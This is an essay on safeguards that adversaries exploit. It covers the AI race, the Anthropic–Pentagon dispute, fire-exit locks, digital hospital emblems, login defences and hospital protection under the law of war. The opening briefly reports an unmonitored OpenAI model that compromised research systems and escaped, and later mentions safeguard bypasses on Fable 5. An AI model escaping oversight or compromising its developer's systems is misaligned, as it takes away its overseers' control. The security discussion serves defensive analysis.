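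A company can therefore pause briefly without dropping out of the race. But a two-week pause is little guide to how far a six-month pause would set a company back, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since the model had also compromised parts of its research systems. The company did not conclude that it could hold back alone indefinitely. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described its appeals for help less than a week after the release. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by the leading companies, with governments helping to monitor and coordinate it.

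The escape is also relevant to the first premise, because OpenAI saved some computing power by leaving the model unmonitored but then lost training time when the model escaped.

### The defence department and Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied Claude to the US defence department since 2025, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial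 governments.

Anthropic had published its rewritten safety policy three days earlier, at the height of the dispute. The policy deals with the risks of developing powerful models, and Anthropic kept both of the limits that the department wanted it to drop. These are reasons to doubt that the department forced the change, despite the timing.

The department made two arguments. The first was that American forces must have the most capable AI, without a supplier's restrictions, to stay ahead of rivals. The second was that a private company should not add its own limits to those the law already places on the armed forces. Officials also said they had no wish to carry out illegal surveillance or to use weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department very little at the time, which weakens the first argument. It does not resolve the second, because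 a commander may reasonably fear that a supplier will interpret a vague limit differently in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each of the two limits. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He opposed mass surveillance as a threat to democracy, because AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life.

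OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the ban and said the agreement had similar limits, though critics doubted the wording was as firm. Still, if the department could accept such limits from one supplier, the need to match China doesn't explain why it punished another for insisting on them. The government also didn't consistently want fewer safeguards. In June it restricted Fable 5 because outsiders had bypassed the model's protections.

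The courts have disagreed about the label. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found the department had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, not responded to a credible threat. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her order lets the department choose another supplier if it dislikes Anthropic's terms, but bars it from using the dispute to make other agencies cut ties or to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

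But the government had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's view that the department had "ample support", and adds that Anthropic was considering its options. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the label excludes the company from military contracts. No later ruling is known, so the label appears to remain in force in December 2026. Both courts were deciding whether the government could lawfully apply the label, not whether Anthropic's limits would have weakened American forces.

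### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The department's rule is looser than Anthropic's limit. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so it can allow weapons that select their own targets.

Most new weapons of that kind need approval from three senior officials before development starts, and again before the armed forces use them. Among other things, the reviewers check whether tests show that the weapon will work as intended against an adversary trying to defeat it. The directive exempts some systems, such as those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

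The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not remove the separate legal review or the general requirement for human judgment. It is not publicly known whether anyone has used the waiver.

This waiver is a more careful response to a dangerous rival than removing the rule, because a named official has to decide that a particular need is urgent, and the rule still applies to every other weapon. But "urgent" has no fixed meaning, so an official who believes that the country is in a permanent race with China could regard almost any new weapon as urgent. Ukraine had clearer evidence of need when it gave software control of the last stretch of its drones' flight, because jamming had already cut some drones' links.

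### Unreliable weapons as a weakness

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the assumption that a military becomes stronger by accepting more risk from its own systems. They define a risk threshold as the level of exposure above which people must act to reduce a danger. Engineers often express this threshold as a number. On one scale for protective equipment, the strictest grade allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment has to act, and the loosest up to one in ten. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize AI companies' frameworks for promising to prevent "catastrophe" without giving such a number.

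Khlaaf and Myers West also dispute the lesson people draw from the Cold War. American engineers developed modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. One of its founders, Chauncey Starr, had worked on the atomic bomb, yet he proposed that nuclear power should expose the public to no more risk than people normally accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now both measure the risks and decide which to accept, and cite a race with China as the reason for accepting more danger.

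The argument that loosening safeguards weakens the military depends on reliability. The tests that protect bystanders from a weapon also show whether it works. General exams, such as sets of puzzles, can't replace these tests, just as an aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" in general. Commercial models also share data and software with civilian products, which gives an enemy more places to tamper with them.

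An army can lose the use of a weapon through a safety failure, without any enemy action, as happened with the American Patriot missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because operators did not understand what the automated system was doing. According to CNAS, after the second incident the US military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion.

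An enemy who studies a weapon can make its faults much worse than tests suggest. A targeting system that errs once in 1,000 trials may err every time someone shows it a pattern that confuses it. An enemy who can trigger such a fault may disable every copy of the system at once, whereas a random fault loses a few battles at most.

Khlaaf and Myers West support their argument with examples and engineering principles, but they don't compare armies that lowered their standards with armies that did not. Armies have good reason to use some unreliable weapons. A cheap drone that misses one time in four is still useful if it lands in an empty field when it misses. High standards matter more when a failure kills friendly troops or civilians, or when the enemy can cause failures at will.

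Not every limit makes a system more reliable. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons rests largely on the claim that models still make too many mistakes, so the argument about reliability applies to it directly. Its other limit is on mass surveillance, which could work perfectly and still be wrong, so anyone defending that limit has to argue that it is worth keeping even if it gives a rival some advantage.

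### Limits that nobody can check

Some rivals do cheat, so a limit without verification may bind only the side that obeys it. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. The Soviet government denied this for years, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

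In 1975 it was true that the Soviet Union accepted no such limit, but the rest of the argument was much weaker. The United States had little to gain by resuming work on germ weapons, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its officials had doubted that germ weapons were of much military use. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly running a programme too. On his account, the rival argument helped to sustain the Soviet programme, although its claim about the Americans was false.

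Checking AI safeguards is harder in some ways than counting missiles. Satellites can't photograph a classifier, and a company or army can change its software the day after an inspection. Outside inspectors therefore need access inside the organisation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including the evaluation group METR, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. Anthropic promises an outside review of its risk reports in some cases, including when the public version of a report on its most capable models omits important information.

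Such checks could help American companies trust one another, but they do not reassure the defence department about Chinese forces, which have no reason to admit American inspectors and would probably learn a good deal by demanding access in return. A limit that is useful only if the rival obeys it too is therefore hard to defend, but the case is much easier for one that benefits the side adopting it whatever the rival does, such as a test that stops a missile battery from shooting down its own side's aircraft.

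## Designs that keep working under exploitation

A fire exit is worth keeping open even if thieves use it, but owners have repeatedly locked exits to prevent theft. On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle shirt factory in New York killed 146 workers. Most of them worked on the ninth floor, where one of the two stairway doors was locked, although state law forbade factories to lock doors during working hours. At closing time the owners sent everyone out through the other door so that a watchman could check their bags. At the owners' manslaughter trial, one of them, Isaac Harris, agreed that the goods they had caught workers taking were worth no more than $25. The judge told the jurors that to convict, they had to be sure the owners knew the door was locked when the fire broke out. The jury acquitted both men.

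A fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 people in September 1991, several of them near locked exits. The owner, Emmett Roe, pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter. Workers said he had ordered the doors locked to stop people from stealing chicken. According to later accounts, the plant also kept one door shut to keep out flies, with a food inspector's approval, so theft may not have been the only reason.

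In August 2004 more than 300 people died in a fire at the Ycuá Bolaños supermarket in Asunción, Paraguay. Survivors said that guards shut the doors after the fire started so that nobody could leave without paying. The owners denied ordering this, but in 2008 a court sentenced the main owner to 12 years in prison, his son to 10 and a guard to 5.

Fear of theft is the most likely motive in all three cases, but there is little evidence of much theft. The known losses at Triangle were tiny, and the guards in Asunción apparently mistook people fleeing a fire for customers who might not pay.

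### Doors that open late

The panic bar was a response to an earlier fire, which killed about 600 people at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre in 1903. Theatres often locked their exits to keep out people without tickets. Carl Prinzler, a hardware salesman, helped develop a bar across the inside of the door that pulled back the latch when anyone pressed against it. This kept out gatecrashers without trapping the audience, but it can't stop shoplifters from leaving through the door, because they are already inside.

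A delayed-exit lock is meant to slow thieves leaving a building. Under American model building codes, pushing on the door for up to three seconds sounds an alarm beside it and starts a countdown that nobody can cancel. The lock opens after 15 seconds, or 30 if local officials allow it. It opens immediately if the sprinklers or an automatic fire detector go off, or if the power fails. The codes allow these locks only in buildings with sprinklers or automatic fire detection, and generally prohibit them in theatres and other places where crowds gather.

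A guard running at four metres a second covers 60 metres in 15 seconds. During that time, the thief stands at the door with the goods while a siren sounds.

| Door | Thief with stolen goods | People escaping a fire | People escaping a gunman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlocked | Can't leave | Trapped | Trapped |
| Panic bar | Leaves at once, perhaps unnoticed | Leave at once | Leave at once |
| Panic bar with alarm | Leaves at once, with a siren | Leave at once | Leave at once |
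| Delayed-exit lock | Waits 15 seconds, with a siren | Leave at once after detection, or wait up to 15 seconds before it | Wait 15 seconds |

The delay reduces protection, as the shoppers in the Las Vegas clothing store found. Codes also require a way for staff to release the locks from a central point, but that helps only if someone is there and knows what is happening. A shop with little theft would do better with an alarmed panic bar, which opens without delay.

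### Authenticating the sign

When adversaries fake the signal that triggers a safeguard, its operator can make the signal harder to forge. In August 2023 someone stopped about 20 trains in north-western Poland by broadcasting the three-tone emergency signal that makes trains brake on a railway radio channel. The radios had no way to verify the sender. If the signal were authenticated, trains could ignore unauthorized senders. This would prevent some false alarms, but trains would also miss a real warning from a railway worker whose radio had the wrong key.

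Anyone with red paint can make a red cross, and the law against perfidy punishes only some of those who misuse it. The ICRC wants a version for computers that is harder to fake. After nearly four years of consultations, it chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM, according to ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. ADEM relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone with the matching public key can check. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out how it works:

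1. A hospital writes an emblem, a short statement that lists the internet addresses or domain names it uses only for medical purposes and the dates when the statement is valid. It normally signs the emblem with its secret key.
2. An authority, such as a government or an aid organisation, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The endorsement can also restrict which addresses the hospital may mark, and for how long.
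3. The hospital and the authority record their main keys in the public logs that browsers use to check website certificates. Neither can then deny having used a key, or show different keys to different people.
4. An army that has chosen a target looks for an emblem, then checks the signatures, the dates, the logged keys and whether it trusts any of the endorsers.

The check can give several results, from an unsigned emblem to one endorsed by an authority the army trusts. Linker strongly recommends against accepting an emblem signed only with an unknown key. An army may already hold the keys of its own government and its allies, but a hospital on the other side will often be endorsed by the enemy government, which has the most to gain from a false endorsement. A second endorsement from a neutral state or an aid organisation would be more convincing.

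No central body will decide who gets a digital emblem. D’Cunha and Vignati, who advise the ICRC, explain that each side's own authorities already decide when and where to display the physical red cross. Hospitals therefore won't have to wait for an outsider's permission in wartime, but nobody can stop a dishonest government from endorsing a military server.

### Checking without warning the target

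An army will not look for emblems if looking gives away its plans. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues point out in *Digital Emblems* (2026) that a target able to detect the check could exploit the emblem as an intrusion alarm. In *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem* (2024), Linker, Basin and colleagues compare a secret check to seeing a flag from a distance. They propose that protected systems send out their emblems unprompted, so that an army never has to request one.

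The first internet standard will instead use the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to turn a website's name into an address. An army's lookup can go unnoticed if there are enough ordinary lookups around it. Designers must state who could still detect it and under what conditions.

Secrecy makes violations harder to prove. A prosecutor might show that an emblem was available when an army attacked a hospital, but not that the army read it. A record of who read an emblem would be better evidence, but Fainchtein and colleagues treat it as incompatible with undetectable checks. They also require that a hospital be able to remove its emblem without a trace, because the emblem may attract attackers. A criminal who wants a ransom, for example, may prefer a victim that urgently needs its computers.

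### What the emblem cannot stop

ADEM proves that a hospital claimed protection for an address, but not what the machine at that address is doing. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways for an administrator to cheat. He can give a hospital's address to a military server, or route the server's traffic through a hospital computer so that it seems to come from there. The signature stays valid in both cases.

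An alternative design for the emblem puts a secret key in a secure part of the protected computer's processor. Each time a program on the computer opens an encrypted connection, the hardware adds proof of which machine the program is running on. An army's server can pose as an ordinary website and check the proof without anyone noticing. The proof takes about 144 milliseconds per connection, which is tolerable. However, the army must first break into the computer and run its own program there, and hospitals may not welcome protection that works only after an intruder has got in. An attacker who extracted the key from the hardware could also copy the emblem to another machine.

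Misuse is harder to notice when a weapon checks emblems automatically. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that a drone may spare a marked target without its operators learning of it. Even if they do learn of it, they may be unable to find out whether the target deserved protection. An army that can't measure the share of false emblems has trouble knowing whether emblems are still worth honouring.

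Some hospitals may not be able to afford an emblem or run the systems it needs. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* emphasises that the emblem creates no new legal protection, so a hospital without one has the same legal protection as before. But once most hospitals carry emblems, an army may start to treat a missing one as evidence that a target is military.

The digital emblem is not yet in use. The ICRC presented a prototype on 9 July 2026, and several national Red Cross societies have tested it. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that further testing will take several years. At the launch, the ICRC's director-general said that no recognised digital emblem existed. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) ("ICRC: a digital humanitarian emblem enters its operational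 phase") lists who would certify the emblem's users among the open questions.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on digital emblems. Under its charter, in IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, the group must agree on requirements, then an overall architecture, and only then a method for finding and checking emblems. It planned to finish reviewing the requirements in November 2025, but in July 2026 they were still a draft, and IETF listed ADEM's specification only as an individual proposal. The UN's telecommunications agency must also help set standards. States would then have to amend a technical annex to Additional Protocol I, which the United States and Israel have not joined, or negotiate a new treaty.

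### Slowing or charging the abuser

Many websites used to lock an account after a few wrong passwords, which stopped attackers from guessing until they found the right one. The lockout also let anyone who knew a username shut out its owner. In 2002 the computer scientists Benny Pinkas and Tomas Sander pointed out that a bidder in an online auction could lock out a rival this way just before the auction closed. Conficker, a worm that began spreading in 2008, locked out many office workers simply because it guessed passwords so often.

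A rate limit slows guessing without locking the account. Suppose each wrong guess from a device doubles the wait before its next one, starting at one second. A user who mistypes twice waits three seconds in all, while an attacker who guesses wrongly 20 times waits more than 12 days. The count must follow the device and not just the account, or the attacker's guesses will make the owner wait too. Microsoft's version keeps separate counts for familiar and unfamiliar locations, so a stranger's guesses usually don't affect an owner who logs in from the usual place.

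Attackers can get around this by using many devices. An attacker with 10,000 hijacked computers, each making ten guesses, can try 100,000 passwords in under nine minutes, so sites still need a limit for the whole account. The US standards agency NIST tells government sites to allow no more than 100 failed attempts in a row. To avoid locking out the owner, it suggests longer waits, puzzles that are hard for software, and lists of known addresses. These measures make lockouts much rarer than a limit of five would, though they can inconvenience an owner who has a new phone or is staying in a foreign hotel.

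Penalizing each attempt also discourages abuse, but only if the penalty falls on the abuser. Anthropic's charge for refused requests doesn't deter an attacker who hides forbidden text in a file for someone else to scan, because the person who scans it is charged. A delay at a fire exit is better targeted, because the person who pushes the door has to wait.

### Confirming the trigger

A keeper who can't tell real alarms from provoked ones can ask for a second piece of evidence. Suppose two detectors each raise a false alarm one night in 100, and the siren sounds only if both go off. If their errors are unrelated, false alarms fall to one night in 10,000. But if each detector detects 95 per cent of fires, the siren will sound for only about 90 per cent, so adding the second detector costs money and means more fires are missed.

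The benefit also disappears if an adversary can fool both detectors with the same trick. A second smoke detector in the same room helps against a faulty sensor but not against someone with a smoke machine. For the same reason, an airliner's radio altimeter is a better check on a spoofed GPS altitude than a second satellite network would be.

Number matching is Microsoft's remedy for floods of login requests like those at Uber. To approve a login, the user must type a two-digit number shown on the login screen, which only a person at that screen should know. A worn-out user who typed a number at random would let the attacker in only about one time in 100. Since May 2023, Microsoft has required number matching for everyone who approves logins through its phone app.

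This is hardening, because the check still protects every login. The drawbacks are small. Users have a little more to do at each login, and Microsoft withdrew its Apple Watch app because it could not support the new check. But an attacker can still phone the user, pretend to be from technical support and read out the number. A fake login page can also show the user the number from the real page.

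In 2022 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended number matching as a stopgap for organisations that could not yet adopt phishing-resistant logins. With these logins, the user's device checks the website's address and will not approve a login on a fake site, however convincing the page looks.

### Falling back to a lesser protection

When a safeguard becomes unusable, its operator can switch to a weaker one. A flight crew that silences the look-ahead terrain warning still has the basic warnings, and a user whose request triggers one of Claude Fable 5's classifiers gets an answer from a less capable model. In both cases the system keeps working with some protection, so the operator is under less pressure to switch everything off.

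An adversary may trigger a fallback deliberately because the weaker mode is easier to attack. Web browsers used to retry a failed secure connection with older forms of encryption so that people could still reach outdated websites. In 2014, researchers at Google showed that an attacker on the same network could make connections fail until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, an 18-year-old standard whose encryption they could partly break. Browser makers responded by removing SSL 3.0. A fallback should therefore withstand attacks from anyone who can trigger it. The basic terrain warnings meet this standard for GPS spoofing because they don't use GPS.

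People also need to know which protections they have lost. An Airbus A330's computers normally stop the pilots from stalling it, which happens when the nose is raised so far that the wings no longer hold the aircraft up. On 1 June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. Because the readings were unreliable, the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without that protection. The pilots pulled the nose up, stalled and never recovered, although a stall warning sounded for almost a minute. All 228 people on board died. The fallback was a reasonable response to bad data, but the French investigators found that the crew never understood they were in a stall.

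### Finding the weakness before an adversary does

A shoplifter could beat a delayed-exit lock if pulling the fire alarm handle released it. American codes avoid this by requiring immediate release when sprinklers or automatic detectors activate, but not when someone pulls the handle. A designer can spot this kind of weakness in one door by asking what each safety response changes and who could exploit the change. But in a factory with hundreds of safety responses, nobody can check every combination by hand.

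In *Safety Graph* (2026), Podder, Hopkins and colleagues at Colorado State University automated this search for industrial plants. They combined three kinds of diagram that engineers usually keep separate. An attack graph shows how an intruder moves from one computer to another, a fault tree shows how small failures lead to large ones, and an event tree lists the safety steps that follow a fault. In the combined model, every step requires certain facts to be true and makes other facts true or false, so a safety step can create the condition that an intruder needs.

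A planning program, like those that work out a robot's moves, then searches for a sequence of steps from a first break-in to a disaster. The team proved that the program will find such a sequence if the model contains one, and that any sequence it finds is valid in the model.

The method was tested on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard example in chemical engineering, with a network of virtual computers to run it. The model had 19 attack nodes, 32 faults and about 190 safety steps. Without the safety steps, the program found that an intruder could cause a pressure fault in four moves but could not go on to rupture the reactor.

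With the safety steps included, the program still found a way to rupture it. The pressure fault set off an alarm, and the procedure required the operator to inspect the controller's program from an engineering workstation. The workstation was normally off the network, and connecting it for the inspection let the intruder reach it and upload a false pressure setting. Further faults then led to the rupture. The team carried out the sequence on the test network to confirm that it worked.

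In the model, either of two changes blocked the attack. The first was to skip the inspection, which kept the workstation offline and let the plant recover normally. A manager who saw only that result might drop the inspection from the procedure, and then nobody would check the controller for tampering. The second, which the team recommended, was to isolate the workstation while the operator uses it. The attack then failed when the intruder tried to find the workstation, so the inspection could stay in the procedure.

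Size is not the main obstacle to using the method. The program solved the test plant in 0.8 seconds, and models five times as large in every respect took minutes. Doubling the length of the attack sequence made the search take about eight times as long, so a half-hour search has a practical limit of around 5,000 steps.

Building the model is harder, because engineers have to list the faults and safety procedures correctly, and experts have to make sure all three diagrams use the same name for the same thing. The search covers only known software flaws, so it can't rule out an attack through a new one. The search has found this kind of weakness in just one simulated plant, which the team built, so it is not known how common such weaknesses are in real plants.

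The model also fixes in advance whether each safety step is done. The team tried different combinations of these decisions, but an operator in the model never changes them in response to the intruder. The search can therefore find an inspection that lets an intruder in, but it can't predict that an operator will stop inspecting after the tenth false alarm.

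## Rules that stop abuse from ending a protection

The people in charge of even a well-designed safeguard can lose patience with it and switch it off. Rules can limit that decision, and the law of war has long had such a rule for hospitals. An army may act against a hospital that its enemy misuses for fighting, but every other hospital keeps its protection, and the misused one keeps part of it.

### How a hospital loses its protection

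The duty to respect and protect hospitals is in Article 19 of the First Geneva Convention for military hospitals, Article 18 of the Fourth for civilian ones, and Article 12 of Additional Protocol I. The exceptions are in Article 21 of the First Convention, Article 19 of the Fourth and Article 13 of the Protocol. Article 11 of Additional Protocol II has a similar rule for civil wars.

A hospital can lose its special protection only if someone uses it for "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian work. *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (Rao and Breitegger, 2025) gives examples of such acts, including storing ammunition, sheltering healthy fighters and keeping a military lookout. A hospital does not lose protection for having armed guards, treating wounded fighters or holding the guns it took from them.

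Rao and Breitegger, who advise the ICRC, describe an invented case in which a missile hits a general hospital with 600 patients. The attackers say it served as an observation post, which the hospital denies. Suppose that soldiers really were on the roof, directing artillery fire. The attackers should then have taken these steps:

1. Establish that the soldiers were using the hospital to direct fire, and were not merely guarding it.
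2. Warn the other side to stop and, whenever appropriate, set a reasonable time limit. An attacker may sometimes skip the warning for other civilian buildings, but not for a hospital. If the soldiers leave, the attacker may take no military action against it.
3. If they stay, check that the part of the hospital they are using is a military objective under Article 52(2) of Protocol I. It must contribute effectively to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage.
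4. Take all feasible precautions, for instance by helping to evacuate patients or choosing a weapon that would damage only the roof. Call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians is still excessive.

In the invented case, nobody gave a warning, so the strike was unlawful even if the soldiers were there. It killed 27 patients and staff, and another 20 critically ill patients died during or soon after the evacuation. An attacker who counted only the people likely to die in the explosion would have missed more than 40 per cent of the deaths.

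In the third step, which is easy to overlook, an attacker must show that the hospital has lost both its special protection as a hospital and its general protection as a civilian building (Jourdan, 2026, *When loss of protection does not permit attack*). If it has lost only its special protection, soldiers may search it or seize hidden weapons, but may not attack it. In its commentary, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a harmful act that would not also make the hospital a military objective, so this distinction may rarely determine whether an attack is allowed. Either way, the patients and any staff who took no part in the misuse remain protected.

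Removing protection from all hospitals would do far more harm. If a city has 20 hospitals with 300 patients each and fighters misuse one, the existing rule puts at most 300 patients at risk, and only after a warning. Removing protection from all 20 would put 6,000 at risk. Fighters would no longer gain from hiding in hospitals, but hospital directors would also lose a reason to keep them out, because their buildings would be targets anyway.

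Armies often break the rule or stretch it. A coalition of aid groups counted 1,111 incidents in 2024 in which health facilities were damaged or destroyed. Russia justified bombing a maternity hospital in Mariupol in March 2022 by alleging that Ukrainian fighters were inside, and Israel justified its November 2023 operation in Gaza's al-Shifa hospital by alleging that Hamas was using it. Maon (2026), the legal director of Médecins Sans Frontières, objects in *Attacks on the medical mission* that each side decides alone, on secret intelligence, whether a hospital has lost its protection. Maon thinks some armies use such claims to hide a policy of depriving the enemy of medical care.

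Maon wants warnings to describe the alleged misuse precisely and to reach the hospital's managers as well as the enemy. The managers could then stop the misuse or correct a mistaken allegation. A precise warning may reveal how the attacker found out, but Maon thinks the hospital's safety matters more.

### Reprisals and why the treaties ban them

A reprisal is a breach of the law of war meant to make an enemy stop its own earlier breach. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in the American Civil War, accepted retaliation as a last resort. Where reprisals are still lawful, they must be a last resort and proportionate to the original breach. The decision must come from the highest level of government, and the reprisals must end when the enemy complies, whereas the negative reciprocity that Geiß feared has no such limits.

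Treaties have gradually reduced the list of permitted targets for reprisals. A 1929 convention banned reprisals against prisoners of war. The 1949 Geneva Conventions also banned them against the wounded, medical staff and hospitals (Article 46 of the First), the shipwrecked (Article 47 of the Second) and civilians in enemy hands (Article 33 of the Fourth). Articles 51 to 56 of Protocol I extended the ban to civilians in general, and to civilian property, cultural sites, food and water supplies, the environment, dams and nuclear power stations.

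Some states were unwilling to give up reprisals completely. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the Protocol would otherwise forbid, after a warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Germany and Italy declared that they would answer serious and systematic violations by all means international law allows. The United States had argued during the negotiations that giving up reprisals would remove an important deterrent.

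The drafters separated one side's duties from the other side's conduct for several reasons. Reprisals usually hurt people who had no part in the original breach. They also tend to provoke more reprisals. In the First World War, governments mistreated prisoners in reprisal for the mistreatment of their own, and each round became the excuse for the next. A state that denies the original breach will treat the enemy's reprisal as the first offence and claim a right to retaliate.

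The Geneva Conventions oblige states to respect them "in all circumstances". The older 1907 Hague Convention on land war applied only if every state in the war had joined it, so one small state outside the treaty could release all the others. Under the current law of treaties, a state can normally suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, but it can't suspend the humanitarian rules that protect people.

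The ban leaves a state whose cities are under attack with fewer ways to respond. It can still strike military targets, prosecute those responsible and seek help from other states, but these measures might not stop the next missile. Retaliation might not stop it either. During the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, both governments described their attacks on each other's cities as retaliation and widened the range of targets as the war went on.

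### Two studies of whether the rules work

The political scientist James Morrow (2009) compared pairs of warring states to examine how closely they followed the laws of war in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, draft chapters of a later book. Chilton explains in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book, that the data cover wars between states from 1899 to 1991 and nine subjects, such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. Morrow rated each side's compliance on each subject as full, high, low or none.

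Of the 947 compliance ratings based on evidence, 41 per cent were full, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none. The two sides usually behaved alike. Their ratings matched in 54 per cent of the cases that Morrow compared, and differed by more than one level in only 7 per cent. The pattern remained when he adjusted for the war's intensity and other factors, which suggests that it did not arise only because both sides were fighting the same kind of war. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded to the other's conduct between 28 and 162 per cent more strongly than in other cases.

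Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes much of this difference to who can break the rule. Soldiers can't use poison gas unless their commanders supply it, so an enemy who suffers a gas attack knows it was policy. But any armed soldier can kill a civilian, and the enemy may not be able to tell whether he had orders. The enemy may then retaliate for a crime that the soldier's government did not want.

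Part of Morrow's theory explains how fear of a breach can cause one. Two enemy soldiers meet and each decides whether to break a rule. If neither does, both get 0, and if both do, both get −1. A soldier who obeys while the other breaks the rule gets V. If V is −3, as it might be for a soldier who accepts a fake surrender, a soldier who expects a trick shoots first, because he gets −1 by shooting and −3 by holding back. If V is −0.5, he does better to hold back even when he expects a breach. Two armies with the same rules and weapons can therefore behave very differently because their soldiers expect different things.

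This logic gives civilians less protection than prisoners. A soldier who may be captured has a personal reason to want both sides to spare prisoners. He gains less when both sides spare civilians, and the civilians he meets usually can't retaliate.

In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Valentino, Huth and Croco studied the intentional killing of civilians in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer civilians than other states. This was true even of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had joined the treaty. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and long wars, and when they had expansive war aims.

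The two studies conflict less than they seem. Valentino and colleagues counted deaths, which fall under the subject where Morrow found the worst compliance, while his finding about ratification combines many subjects. Stronger reciprocity can also leave average compliance unchanged, as this example with invented numbers shows.

| | Chance of complying if the enemy complies | Chance of complying if the enemy doesn't | Average if half of enemies comply |
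|---|---|---|---|
| Not both bound by the treaty | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Both bound by the treaty | 80% | 30% | 55% |

In this example the treaty makes each side respond more strongly to both good and bad conduct, so someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that it did nothing. Morrow's simplest tables also showed little difference between states that had and had not ratified. The effect appeared only after he accounted for the subject and the enemy's conduct, and even then joint ratification raised full compliance only slightly.

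Neither study can prove what a treaty caused, because states that intend to obey may be more likely to ratify. Chilton reports Morrow's example of German prisoner camps in the Second World War, where about 4 per cent of Western prisoners died, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. The Western powers had ratified the prisoner convention and the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi leaders also regarded Soviet prisoners as racially inferior and deliberately let huge numbers starve, so the lack of reciprocity is at best part of the explanation.

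Both studies also leave out civil wars, which are now more common than wars between states. The evidence suggests that a treaty on hospitals and other protected places works best when both sides have something to lose and can tell who broke the rule. A treaty alone gives weak protection to people whose deaths would help the enemy win.

Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* also reports that violations tend to occur early in a war. The first side to break a rule isn't retaliating for a breach of that rule, so many violations probably begin because one side hopes to gain an advantage, even if later ones are retaliation.

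### How the red cross emblem has survived misuse

The red cross has protected medical services since 1864, and armies have misused it for much of that time. Morrow quotes the scholar James Garner, who wrote after the First World War that armies were "under a strong temptation" to misuse the emblem. Garner thought soldiers had sometimes fired on genuine medical posts because they sincerely believed the enemy was abusing the emblem.

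Both sides in a war have wounded, so both lose if the emblem stops working. In the white-flag model, this makes B high, which raises the share of fakes an army will tolerate. The law also punishes the person who misuses the emblem. A bill explained by the Government of Trinidad and Tobago, for example, requires official permission to display protected emblems and punishes abuse with a fine or six months in prison. Such laws also cover peacetime use, which helps stop the cross from becoming a general sign for anything medical.

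A case in Colombia shows how trust in the red cross emblem can recover after misuse. In July 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as aid workers rescued 15 hostages from the FARC, a rebel army, and one of the soldiers wore the emblem. President Álvaro Uribe admitted this and apologised to the ICRC. The FARC had a good excuse to refuse further dealings with the ICRC, but in February 2009 it handed over six more hostages to a mission that included the organisation, probably because it still needed a neutral party to collect them.

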